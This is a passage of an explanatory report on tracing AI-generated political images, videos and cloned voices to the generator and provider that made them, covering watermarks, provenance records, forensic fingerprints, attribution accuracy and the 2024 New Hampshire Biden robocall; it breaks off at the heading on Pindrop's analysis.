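# Tracing Synthetic Political Media to the Generator That Made It, and What Follows for the Provider

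## What it means to trace a fake to its generator

Generator attribution means establishing which artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a given image, video or audio clip. Investigators use it when a fake of a politician spreads and someone needs to know more than whether the clip is real. A public map of such fakes, the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, begins in September 2023. That month, days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, audio clips spread in which the leader of a liberal party appeared to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Four months later, a robocall using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire. A fake qualifies as election-related on the map if it uses a politician's likeness, if a candidate or party made or spread it, or if it directly concerns candidates, parties or the voting process.

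Attribution means identifying which generator made a piece of media, while detection means only deciding whether it is AI-generated. Attribution is harder, according to *IncreFA* (2026), a paper on image attribution. It requires choosing among many generators, with new ones still appearing, whereas a detector chooses between two answers.

### How generators make pictures and voices

Many current image generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to a huge collection of pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the user's text prompt to guide each step. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a final component, the decoder, expands into pixels. Many video generators apply the same procedure to a sequence of frames together, so that a face stays consistent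 between frames.

Voice cloning needs a text and a short recording of the target speaker. A typical system turns the recording into a numerical description of the voice, then uses that description and the text to generate a map of which frequencies are loud at each moment of the new speech. Finally, a vocoder converts the map into sound.

These components differ from one generator to the next, and each can leave slight regularities in the output. The developer can also deliberately add a mark at several points in the process. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, lists methods that hide a pattern in the starting noise and others that alter the finished pixels or audio samples.

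### Providers, platforms and the two kinds of model

The provider of a generator is the company or group that develops it and either offers it as a service or releases it for others to run. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, studied 43 bills and laws, most of them American, and found that the meanings of key terms vary from one text to another. Their own definition of "model provider" also includes companies that only pass on access to someone else's model. Under that definition, if a photo app sends its users' prompts to a larger company's generator, a complaint could go to either firm.

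A platform is a service on which people publish and spread media, such as X, Facebook, YouTube or TikTok. Google both builds generators and owns a platform, YouTube.

Users of a closed model send prompts to the provider's servers and get outputs back, while the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) stay private. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where no provider sees the prompt. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that misuse of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

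### Four kinds of evidence

A forensic fingerprint is an unintended statistical trace that a generator leaves in its output; *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) compares it to the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every photograph. A watermark is a signal, imperceptible to people, that the provider adds to the content for a matching detector to find. A provenance record is signed metadata attached to the file, describing how the content was made and with what tool; the main kind, Content Credentials, follows an open standard from C2PA, an industry coalition. Provider records are the data a service keeps about its accounts, their prompts and their outputs.

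The word "fingerprint" has a second meaning that causes confusion. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, use it for a short code that software computes from a file and compares with a database of stored codes. That technique finds copies of files already on record, so it doesn't help with a picture that nobody has catalogued.

Of the four, only the forensic fingerprint needs no cooperation from the provider. An examiner needs just the suspect image and enough sample images from the candidate generators to learn their traces. *IncreFA* also describes inversion, in which the examiner works backwards from the image to the internal starting point from which a candidate model would have produced it. Inversion usually requires the model's weights, so outsiders can try it on an open-weight model, but only the provider can try it on a closed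 one. Watermarks, signed records and account logs exist only if the provider has chosen to create them or a law has required it to.

### Five questions about one photograph

In an invented case, an anonymous account on X posts a photo nine days before a state election. It shows a candidate for governor accepting a thick envelope from a property developer in a car park. The candidate denies that the meeting took place. Investigators can ask five questions about the photo, each narrower than the one before.

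| Question | Where the evidence comes from | What the answer could support |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI-generated? | Detectors, marks in the file, ordinary reporting | A label on the post, a published fact-check |
| Which model family made it? | Forensic fingerprints | A decision about whom to ask; a link to other fakes |
| Which provider's service? | Watermark, signed record, the provider's own confirmation | A complaint or subpoena to the provider; a regulator's inquiry; a claim against the provider if it breached a duty |
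| Which account? | Provider records | An account ban; a subpoena for the subscriber's details |
| Which person? | Payment and connection data, devices, witnesses | A fine, prosecution or lawsuit against the maker |

Detection can mislead even when the detector works. If the photo is genuine, an ally of the candidate could run it through an AI editor that changes a patch of sky. The new file would carry an accurate record of AI editing, and a careless checker would report the bribe as synthetic. Young and colleagues analyze this attack and recommend that checking tools show which region changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. OpenAI, whose images carry both a watermark and Content Credentials, cautions in its help pages that a positive result shows only that one of its tools processed the content, not how much of it the tool made.

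To identify the model family, investigators usually rely on a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to recognize the traces of particular generators. A closed-set classifier chooses from a fixed list. If it has learned ten generators and the photo came from an eleventh, it will still name one of the ten. An open-set method can also answer "none of these", which is useful because, as *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) explains, developers release new models continuously, so any fixed list soon becomes outdated. The key measure is the false attribution rate, the share of items *not* made by a generator that the method wrongly assigns to it. Even a correct answer may not identify a company, since many unrelated services can run the same open-weight model.

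A watermark or signed record can lead investigators directly to a provider. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's developer documentation for its checking service, describes an interface that can return the issuer of an image's signed record, the name of the model and the time of generation. For the invented photo, that would be enough to send the company a request specifying the file, the model and the minute it was generated.

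OpenAI's signals carry no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt, and its documentation tells developers not to infer an account or an individual from a result. Other designs could identify the user. NIST notes that a watermark with enough capacity can carry a unique identifier or a link, and a provider could make that identifier point to a user. NIST also suggests that a service could store its past outputs and check whether a suspect file closely matches one of them, though in 2024 researchers had hardly studied how well this would scale or how it would affect privacy. In either case, the provider holds the information linking the file to an account, and an outsider needs its cooperation or a court order to get it.

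Finding the account behind a fake still doesn't identify the person who used it. Cybersecurity investigators have faced this problem for longer, and Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three meanings of attribution: finding the machine, finding the person who pressed the keys, and finding the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's scenario, an attack on a US military computer comes from a machine in Arkansas. Investigators use its internet address to identify the service provider, then subpoena the subscriber's name, if the logs still exist. The subscriber is Karen, aged 84, but a man in Greece has taken over her computer. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is friends with an intelligence officer.

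The same gap can exist with the car-park photo. Someone might have paid for the generator account with a stolen card or borrowed its login, and whoever typed the prompt might have been acting for a campaign consultant who never used the tool. The generator's provider has records of the account that made the picture, the platform has records of the account that posted it, and the two accounts may belong to different people.

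Naming the party responsible for a fake requires evidence from outside the file. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) combines technical traces with the behaviour of the accounts that spread a story and with its political context. Under its framework, an investigation may identify only "actors based in country X", or it may tie an organisation to a government through procurement contracts, or name individuals and the authority they worked under. The claims that a deepfake was "made with provider Y's tool" and "made by country X" rest on different evidence, and proving one does not prove the other.

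### Why a missing mark proves nothing

If a checking tool finds no watermark or signed record in the photo, that does not prove the meeting happened, though the candidate's opponents may present it as proof. OpenAI says its own images can come back as "not detected" if someone stripped the metadata, if compression or cropping degraded the watermark, or if the picture came from an older model or predates the marking scheme. As of November 2026, the company also does not mark images that developers make through its API with some models it is about to retire, such as gpt-image-1. Its checker does not look for other companies' output. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore says that the public tool will draw no firm conclusion when it finds nothing.

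The inference is even weaker across the wider range of generators. Many makers of image tools have little incentive to mark anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance result until adoption of the C2PA standard spreads.

A negative result is weak evidence that a photo is real. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator thinks a photo is equally likely to be real or fake, and that half of all fakes carry a mark the tool can read while real photos never do. Finding no mark then lowers the chance of a fake from 50% to 33%. If only a tenth of fakes carry a readable mark, the chance falls only to 47%. The second figure is more realistic in a smear case, because the relevant fakes come from people who mean to deceive, and they can pick a tool that adds no mark or strip the mark.

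If audiences come to expect a signed record, they may also dismiss genuine footage that lacks one. Young and colleagues give the example of citizens who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools.

### What accountability can mean for a provider

If the evidence leads to a provider, people who call for accountability may want any of four things, each of which depends on a different finding.

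They may want the provider to disclose its output by marking it, offering a public way to check for the mark, and answering when asked whether a file is its own. Commercial motives often discourage this. Fábrega and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly for fear of losing users. In October 2026 the company announced text marking in the EU to comply with the EU AI Act, which suggests that legal pressure can change a provider's decision.

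People who trace a fake may want the provider to enforce its own rules, which usually means closing the account of someone who broke a ban on deceptive political content. This requires identifying the account, which a service with logs may be able to do but the publisher of a downloadable model rarely can. Or they may want the provider to change its safeguards, for example by adding a filter that refuses requests for realistic pictures of a named candidate. For this the provider needs to know that its tool made the fake, and preferably with what prompt, but not who made it.

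To establish legal liability, and so justify a fine or an award of damages, a regulator or plaintiff must show which duty the provider broke, as well as that its tool made the file. OpenAI states that a watermark alone does not establish who is legally responsible. The company has an interest in that position, but the reasoning is sound, because a provider can have made the tool behind a fake and still have met all its duties.

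Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that fails to mark synthetic media can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. But investigators cannot trace an unmarked fake by its mark. They would have to rely on forensic fingerprints or the provider's logs, and then rule out that somebody removed the mark later. Instead of tracing a viral fake, a regulator would often do better to generate a few hundred images with the service and check whether they carry the mark.

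## The traces image and video generators leave

Researchers have tested forensic fingerprints mostly on images and less on video. Cloned speech leaves different traces. In the laboratory, the best image classifier now identifies the generator from a list of more than 25 with at least 95% accuracy. Accuracy falls when the true source is missing from the list, and even an accurate tool can be wrong more often than right when it attributes an image to a generator that few people use.

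### Upsampling, decoders and frequency patterns

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a popular open-weight model, represents a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as a compressed grid of 128 by 128 positions. The decoder turns each position into a block of 8 by 8 pixels by doubling the grid's width and height three times, a process called upsampling.

Suppose one row of the grid holds the values 10, 20, 30. Some decoders double its length by inserting zeros (10, 0, 20, 0, 30, 0) and others by repeating values (10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30). A small learned filter then slides along the row to smooth the result. Unless the filter blends old and new positions perfectly, an alternation remains that repeats every two pixels. Later doublings stretch the spacing to four pixels and then eight. The decoder applies the same filters throughout every picture, so the pattern recurs in all of its output, though it is too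 weak for a viewer to notice.

Such patterns are easier to find in a picture's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are the broad changes in brightness that make up faces and skies, and high frequencies are the changes from one pixel to the next. A pattern that repeats every few pixels adds energy at fixed points in the spectrum. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* compares the average spectra of images from 25 generators, and each generator's spectrum has a distinct and stable shape.

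The same team checked that its classifier relies on this fine texture. When they filtered out the lower half of the frequency range, which carries most of the visible content, the classifier still identified the right generator for 46.1% of images. When they filtered out the upper half, accuracy fell to 13.8%, while random guessing would score 4%. They also laid the fine texture of one generator's images over real photographs, flat grey fields and other generators' pictures, and the stronger they made the texture, the more often the classifier attributed the result to that generator.

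It is still unclear how much of the trace comes from the model's weights and how much from settings such as the number of denoising steps. One of the team's two main benchmarks used a single group of settings for each generator, and the settings behind the other are unknown, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects. A user who changes the settings may also change the trace.

### The residual method

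The first procedure came from camera forensics, in which examiners match a photograph to a camera by its sensor noise. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2019), in *Do GANs Leave Artificial Fingerprints?*, looked for an equivalent in generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading type of image generator. The method has three steps:

1. Run an image *x* through a denoising filter *D* and subtract the result from the original. The residual, *r* = *x* − *D*(*x*), contains fine noise and very little of the scene.
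2. Average the residuals of many images from one generator: *F* = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*. Noise that varies at random from picture to picture shrinks in proportion to the square root of *n*, so 400 images reduce it to a twentieth. What the images have in common stays, and this average is the generator's fingerprint.
3. Compute the residual of a suspect image and correlate it, pixel by pixel, with the fingerprint of each candidate. The highest correlation indicates the likeliest source.

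Yu, Davis and Fritz (2019), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a neural network on labelled images to recognise the fingerprints GANs leave. They found that even small differences in training gave GANs distinguishable fingerprints. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which a GAN's architecture left a consistent fingerprint even after researchers had retrained or fine-tuned the model. A trace can identify either a single model or a group of related models, and an examiner needs to know which kind a method detects.

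The correlation in the third step works only if the pixels line up. Cropping or resizing the picture shifts them, and the match weakens.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Recent classifiers learn directly from raw pixels and do not depend on position. The one in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* cuts an image into 64-by-64-pixel squares. A small neural network scores each square for every candidate generator, and the classifier picks the generator with the highest average score.

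The team trained the network on 750 images from each generator and tested it on 400 others. On DRAGON, a benchmark in which 25 recent models generated images from the same captions, the network was right 98.9% of the time. On OpenFake, which has 27 open and commercial generators and more varied images, it was right 95.0% of the time. The best rival method scored 62.0% on DRAGON and 57.3% on OpenFake.

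Much of the gain comes from using small squares of each picture. In a version of the test with only 75 training images per generator, a network given whole pictures was right 51.7% of the time. A network given 64-pixel squares was right 86.9% of the time from a single square, and 98.6% of the time when its results were averaged across a picture's squares. If someone has used a generator to alter only part of a real photograph, fewer squares may carry the trace, and averaging would dilute it.

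A tool's score also depends on which generators it has to tell apart. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho (2025) trained one version of their tool on real photographs and three generators with quite different designs. It had an F1 score, which combines missed and false matches, of 97.3 out of 100 on those sources. Another version, trained on all eight generators in the GenImage benchmark, scored only 80.4. Three of the eight, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a Chinese model called Wukong, left traces that overlapped heavily.

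A closed-set classifier may also lack a category for real photographs. The 25-generator model has none, so it will attribute a genuine picture to one of its 25 generators. Investigators should therefore determine whether a picture is synthetic before using such a tool to identify its generator. Wang and colleagues' method follows this order, running detection before attribution.

### Allowing "none of these"

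The simplest way to make a classifier open-set is to set a confidence threshold. If the best candidate's score falls below the threshold, the tool labels the image "unknown". A higher threshold rejects more images from unfamiliar generators, but also more images whose generators the tool could have named correctly.

Researchers summarize this trade-off with the open-set classification rate, or OSCR. At each confidence threshold, they measure the share of images from known generators that the tool names correctly with enough confidence, and the share of images from unfamiliar generators that it wrongly assigns to a known one. OSCR is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. A perfect tool scores 1, while a tool that never confuses the known generators but is just as confident about unfamiliar ones scores about 0.5.

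The OpenFake experiment shows how much harder attribution is when some generators are missing from the training data. The team trained the classifier on 17 of the 27 generators, held out the other ten, and repeated this with five random selections. Accuracy on the 17 averaged 95.8%, and the OSCR was 0.875. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues report a similar gap, with 97.3% closed-set accuracy and an OSCR of 0.851.

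The results for individual generators are much less reassuring than the OSCR of 0.875. The table shows some of them, with the threshold set so that the tool accepts 95% of images from the generators it was trained on.

| Generator left out of training | Share of its images that the tool rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 77% |
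| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL Juggernaut, a fine-tune of SDXL | 18% |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Averaged over every generator left off its list in the five rounds, the tool rejected about 52% of images and confidently gave the rest a wrong name. Some of these errors are mild, since calling an SDXL fine-tune "SDXL" still identifies the right family. The DALL·E 3 errors are more serious, because the tool assigned 97% of those images to a generator from another line. Some figures, including the one for Midjourney 6, come from a single round, so the exact percentages could change.

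Many providers have the narrower question of whether their own model made a picture. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) study this question for DALL·E 3 in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*. They trained a simple classifier on 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 from each of three other generators. They then measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random DALL·E 3 image above a random image from another source. The AUC was about 0.99 against the three generators used in training, but 0.93 against both Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly and 0.86 against SDXL, none of which the classifier had trained on. When they added unlabelled pictures of the kind found online, including some from Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL, the average AUC for those three rose from 0.90 to 0.93.

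Even a provider with full access to its own model can misattribute images. Thieu and colleagues note that OpenAI's internal DALL·E 3 classifier flagged about 5–10% of images from other AI models as DALL·E 3 images.

### Learning a new generator from a few examples

With few-shot methods, researchers don't have to collect thousands of labelled images from each new generator. They first train a network on images from many older generators, so that it learns which kinds of texture tend to distinguish one from another. The examiner then gives it a handful of images from each new candidate. In a common version, the program turns every image into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each candidate, and assigns the suspect image to the candidate whose average is closest to the image's own list.

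*Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* tests whether a tool can identify generators it was not trained on from a few example images, using 45 generators and 1.17 million synthetic images. In each of three rounds, the team trained the tool on 30 generators and tested it on the other 15, giving it ten example images from each of the 15. It chose correctly 75.3% of the time among five candidates and 53.5% among 15, compared with 20% and about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose a great deal between one example and ten, but further examples added progressively less. The team deliberately left out fine-tuned variants, so the scores apply to generators with clearly different designs.

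In retrieval, a closely related approach, the investigator searches a database of sample images from each generator for the closest match to the suspect picture. The method of Wang and colleagues first strips out most of the visible content. It changes each color value, from 0 to 255, to 0 if the value is divisible by 8 (meaning its last three binary digits are zero) and to 255 otherwise, so 200 becomes 0 and 203 becomes 255. A neural network converts the resulting noise map into a list of numbers and finds the closest list in the database.

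An investigator can extend the method to a new generator by adding a few of its pictures to the database, and can show a court or an editor the reference images behind a match. But accuracy is modest. With ten reference images per source, the method identified the correct source 54.0% of the time on GenImage, compared with 11.1% for guessing. It recognized 98.5% of pictures from BigGAN, an older GAN, but only 13.1% of those from Wukong. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when the method only had to distinguish between real photos, GAN images, Midjourney images and images from other diffusion models.

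The patch classifier did better on the same few-shot test, scoring about 72% with ten images per generator, though ten images still don't match the results from hundreds. With the full training data for ten new OpenFake generators, the team could add them by refitting only the network's last layer, which took about two minutes. The classifier then identified the new generators correctly 85.1% of the time, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%.

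### What compression, resizing and reposting do

Image compression discards fine texture first. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by storing high frequencies coarsely, and blurring or shrinking a picture also removes them. Platforms commonly resize and recompress uploads, so a picture that has passed through several accounts may have lost much of its trace.

Training can make up for part of this loss. Retraining the patch classifier on compressed, blurred or resized copies of images lowered its accuracy on untouched pictures only from 98.9% to 98.0%, and made it rely on lower, more durable frequencies. With the upper half of the frequency range filtered out, it still identified the right generator 83.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the original version. The retrained classifier's accuracy declined gradually under compression, resizing and cropping, and fell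 most under heavy blur.

The few-shot classifier similarly held up within the range of damage used in training and under somewhat heavier JPEG compression, but its accuracy dropped noticeably under stronger blur. Wang and colleagues found their retrieval method robust to JPEG compression, though they tested only fairly mild settings, down to quality 85 out of 100. Blur, however, directly distorted the low-order digits the method reads.

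Images degrade more in real circulation than in these tests. The patch classifier was tested on one kind of damage at a time, whereas a reposted picture may have been resized, screenshotted and compressed twice. None of these image papers reports, among its main results, accuracy on pictures uploaded to a real platform and downloaded again. Until one does, the 95–99% scores are best read as an upper limit for a viral fake, and an investigator should try to find the earliest surviving copy.

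People can also weaken the traces deliberately, and the experiment with transplanted texture shows that a picture can carry a trace from a generator that did not make it. The patch classifier's team did not test it against deliberate evasion. A forensic match is therefore weaker evidence when somebody had a motive to frame a particular company or tool.

### Video

A video offers more evidence than a photograph, because generators can leave regularities in motion as well as in each frame. But video compression stores many frames as changes from their neighbours, which can obscure or destroy small traces, and video generators vary more in design than image generators do.

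The strongest video results come from Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, a project from YouTube, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Riverside. Their system turns each frame into numbers with a pretrained image network, then uses a second network to track how the frames relate over time. They first trained it to tell real videos from synthetic ones. Then, using only 0.5% of the clips with source labels, they trained it to separate 19 generators from one another and from real footage, concentrating on the pairs of clips it found hardest to tell apart.

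SAGA was right 95.0% of the time, or 97.4% after training on all the labelled clips. The first figure is close to the image results, but accuracy varied widely between generators. Average accuracy was about 89% when all 20 categories, including real footage, were weighted equally. SAGA recognized 99.3% of clips from MoonValley, a commercial service, but 73.3% from OpenAI's Sora and 56.6% from DynamiCrafter, an open model. All the Sora scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test included only about 15 Sora clips. The video collection dates from 2024, so it lacks newer generators.

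When a video's specific generator is hard to identify, SAGA can instead identify the team that developed it or the version of Stable Diffusion it is built on. It was correct 97.8% of the time for the team and 98.5% of the time for the Stable Diffusion version. An investigator could therefore report a team or base model with more confidence than an exact product. For OpenAI's videos, though, the team-level score was only 66.7%.

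Cheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution*, extend retrieval to video. Their program rounds off the colors in each frame and subtracts the result from the original, leaving a residual much like the one in the 2019 method. It combines the residuals, their changes between frames, and the original frames, then looks for the nearest reference clip. With one reference clip per source, the method was right 32.8% of the time among eight generators and real footage. It correctly matched only 11.6% of clips from Pika, a commercial generator, and 8.5% of real videos.

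The next table sets the image and video results side by side. The studies used different data, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Generators | Examples from each generator | Sources used in training | Sources new to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* | 25 and 27 | 750 | 98.9% and 95.0% | OSCR 0.875 |
| Álvarez Urueña and colleagues | 8 | 150 as references | F1 97.3 | F1 52.3 |
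| Thieu and colleagues | DALL·E 3 against others | 200 of DALL·E 3, 67 of each other | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.90 |
| *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* | 45 | 10 | None reported | 75.3% among 5, 53.5% among 15 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | 10 | None reported | 54.0% |
| Kundu and colleagues (video) | 19 | 0.5% of labelled clips | 95.0% | None reported |
| Cheng and colleagues (video) | 8 | 1 | None reported | 32.8% |

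For generators that the tool has trained on, overall accuracy is only a few points lower for video than for images, but the gap widens when every generator counts equally. It is clearer still with a single example from each source, where accuracy is about 33% for video and 40% to 52% for images in comparable tests. There is little evidence on unfamiliar video generators. SAGA's plots show some of them forming their own clusters, which is encouraging, but the main paper gives no attribution scores for open-set tests or for compressed video. An investigator would most want these two results when tracing a viral clip of a politician, which is usually both compressed and of unknown origin.

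### Shared parts and blurred families

Classifiers most often confuse generators that share components. On the two large image benchmarks, about 85% of the patch classifier's errors confused models from the same family or neighbouring early versions of Stable Diffusion. DRAGON includes roughly ten models that use the same SDXL autoencoder, the component that compresses images and decodes them. Models that use the same decoder share some of the traces it leaves.

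The classifier's internal features reproduce part of the generators' family tree, although the classifier was never given that tree. Seven of the eight models in the Flux family, a popular line of image generators, fell into a single group. One of the seven was HiDream, which reuses Flux's autoencoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a new design and a new autoencoder, stood apart from older Stable Diffusion models. Models from different brands may therefore leave similar traces if they share a component, and models with the same brand name may leave unrelated ones.

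Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new pictures, usually leaves most of the original model in place. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* cites hundreds of thousands of variants on public model-sharing sites, which makes a complete reference collection impossible. A provider's own updates cause a similar problem. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues trained one version of their tool on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other generators, and it had an F1 score of 43.2 when they tested it on version 1.5 with 150 reference images.

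A careful examiner might conclude that the invented car-park photo came from "the SDXL family", which would narrow the search but not identify a provider.

### How much a match is worth

Even a reliable match needs to be weighed against how common the generator is. Suppose a tool recognizes 95% of the fakes that model A makes, and its false attribution rate for A is 3%. If A made 10% of all fakes in circulation, then out of 1,000 fakes:

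- A made 100, and the tool correctly assigns 95 of them to A.
- Other generators made 900, and the tool wrongly assigns 27 of them to A.

Suppose a tool correctly attributes 95% of model A's fakes to A but also wrongly attributes 3% of all other fakes to A. If A made 100 of 1,000 fakes, the tool would attribute 122 to A, 95 of them correctly, so a match would be right about 78% of the time. If A made only 100 of 10,000 fakes, the tool would attribute 95 to A correctly and 297 wrongly, so a match would be right about 24% of the time, even though the tool's accuracy is unchanged. For a match to be right 95% of the time, A would need to have made about 38% of all fakes.

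The false attribution rate matters just as much. If it were 5% or 10%, the range that OpenAI reported for its DALL·E 3 classifier on other models' images, the 78% would fall to about 68% or 51%. A single average can mislead too, because errors cluster among related models. A tool might have a false attribution rate of 3% overall but a far higher one for fine-tunes of A. If many of the fakes in a campaign came from such a fine-tune, a match to A would be much weaker evidence than the average rate implies.

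Investigators rarely know what share of political fakes each generator makes, but they can look for other evidence about the source. If the account that posted a picture had earlier shared images with model A's watermark, A is a more likely source even before any forensic test, and a match to A then deserves more weight. Testing more pictures from the same campaign helps less than it seems to, because if they all came from a model related to A that the tool doesn't cover, the tool could wrongly attribute every one to A.

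## Tracing a cloned voice: the New Hampshire robocall

Synthetic speech carries traces of its generator too. In January 2024 Pindrop, a company that sells software to combat voice fraud, used these traces to identify the likely generator of the fake Biden robocall, working only from a recording of a phone call. The man who made the fake later confirmed the finding. The fines and court orders in the case rested on other evidence, mostly phone companies' records.

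### How software tells one speech generator from another

A digital recording is a series of measurements of air pressure, typically 16,000 a second in speech research and 8,000 on a traditional phone line. Software divides the series into frames a few hundredths of a second long and calculates how loud each frequency is in each frame.

Spectral traces are irregularities in those frequencies. Many come from the vocoder, and they tend to be clear in hissing consonants such as *f* and *s*. Timing traces lie in the length of pauses, the rhythm of syllables and changes in pitch. As with images, a neural network condenses the whole clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the software compares with embeddings from known generators.

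Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, built one of the most accurate systems of this kind. They start with a network that other researchers had trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabeled speech. They run a clip through it and average the values at the fourth of its 24 layers over the clip, which gives 1,024 numbers. They then train one more layer to transform these numbers so that clips from the same generator cluster tightly around a reference point. The program picks the generator whose reference point is at the smallest angle to the suspect clip, or labels the clip "unknown" if even that angle is too wide.

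The team tested the system on MLAAD, a public collection of 678 hours of synthetic speech from 140 generators in 51 languages. With 120 generators on the list, it identified the right one for 98.2% of clips. It sometimes confused versions of one product, such as Llasa-1B and Llasa-3B. When the team merged such versions, which cut the list to 110, accuracy rose to 99.8%. As with images, a generator's family is easier to identify than its version.

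The team kept 20 generators out of training to test whether the program could label clips from unfamiliar generators "unknown". They used ten to set a threshold that catches 95% of such clips, and tested on the other ten. The program wrongly labeled 2.0% of clips from known generators "unknown". A standard classifier working from the same 1,024 numbers was almost as accurate on the known generators (99.6%) but wrongly labeled 16.5% of their clips "unknown". About one in 20 clips from unfamiliar generators still gets past the threshold and is attributed to a generator that didn't make it.

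These results look much better than the open-set results for images, though ten test generators is a small sample and MLAAD's clips are clean files straight from the generator.

### Generators missing from the list

A list of 110 speech generators also goes out of date. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) calls it impractical to retrain a classifier for every new release and points to source verification as the alternative. In source verification, software compares the suspect clip with reference clips from one generator and decides whether the same generator made them all.

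*Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) removes the need for reference clips. Its system learns to place sound clips and written descriptions of generators in the same space, with each clip near the description of its source. For generators absent from training, its mean reciprocal rank was 58.4%. This measure averages scores of 1 when the correct generator ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, ⅓ when it ranks third, and so on. A system that always ranked the correct generator second would score 50%. A ranking of that quality gives an investigator leads but would not justify accusing a company. When the top answer was wrong, it was often a generator that shared the true one's vocoder or overall design.

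A court may also want to know why software attributed a clip to a particular generator. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) adapts a method from image recognition that learns typical fragments of each generator's spectrograms, which plot a sound's frequencies over time. An examiner can then look at the fragments that a suspect clip resembles.

### What a phone line does to the traces

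A political robocall travels through a phone network, and the copy an analyst receives may also have passed through voicemail and a messaging app. Each step can compress the sound or cut off part of its frequency range. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, measured how well audio can still be attributed after one such step.

Shi trained classifiers on clean speech, then tested them on clips compressed with common codecs (programs that shrink audio for transmission). On one dataset, the best classifier had an F1 score of about 98 out of 100 on clean clips. MP3 compression at 8 kilobits per second, a very low setting, lowered that score by 53.5 points. The classifier was choosing among only three to five generators, so the remaining score of about 45 was closer to what guessing would produce than to its clean score.

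Milder settings did less harm. Opus, a codec widely used for internet calls, lowered the same classifier's score by about 11 points at 16 kilobits per second and by more than 39 at 6 kilobits. One modern neural codec had no measurable effect at its highest setting. No single measure of sound quality predicted the damage. When Shi removed all frequencies above 4,000 hertz, roughly what a traditional phone line does, attribution scores fell about 15 points more than the drop in measured quality would suggest. The classifier that held up better on one dataset could do worse on the other.

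Shi tested no remedies. *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes* (Klein, Tak and colleagues at Pindrop, 2026) measured the effect of phone audio's narrower frequency range separately from that of phone codecs. According to the summary in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), training on deliberately distorted speech meaningfully reduced the errors. So part of the loss is recoverable, provided the tool's developer expected phone audio.

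### The calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had used a cloned voice before. In September 2023, according to the League of Women Voters' *Complaint* (2024), he sent 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina a survey call that imitated Senator Lindsey Graham's voice. He had also worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden in the primaries, though he says the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the New Hampshire calls.

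In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, reconstructed the weekend from emails and interviews. At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20, 2024, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans and an acquaintance who knew AI tools. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150. Carpenter has said the clone took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

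On Sunday evening, two days before the primary, a company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. The cloned Biden voice told them to "save" their vote for November. Kramer had the caller ID show a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair. Sullivan was leading an effort to have voters write in Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. Voice Broadcasting also added a closing sentence, in a different voice, telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

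### Pindrop's analysis

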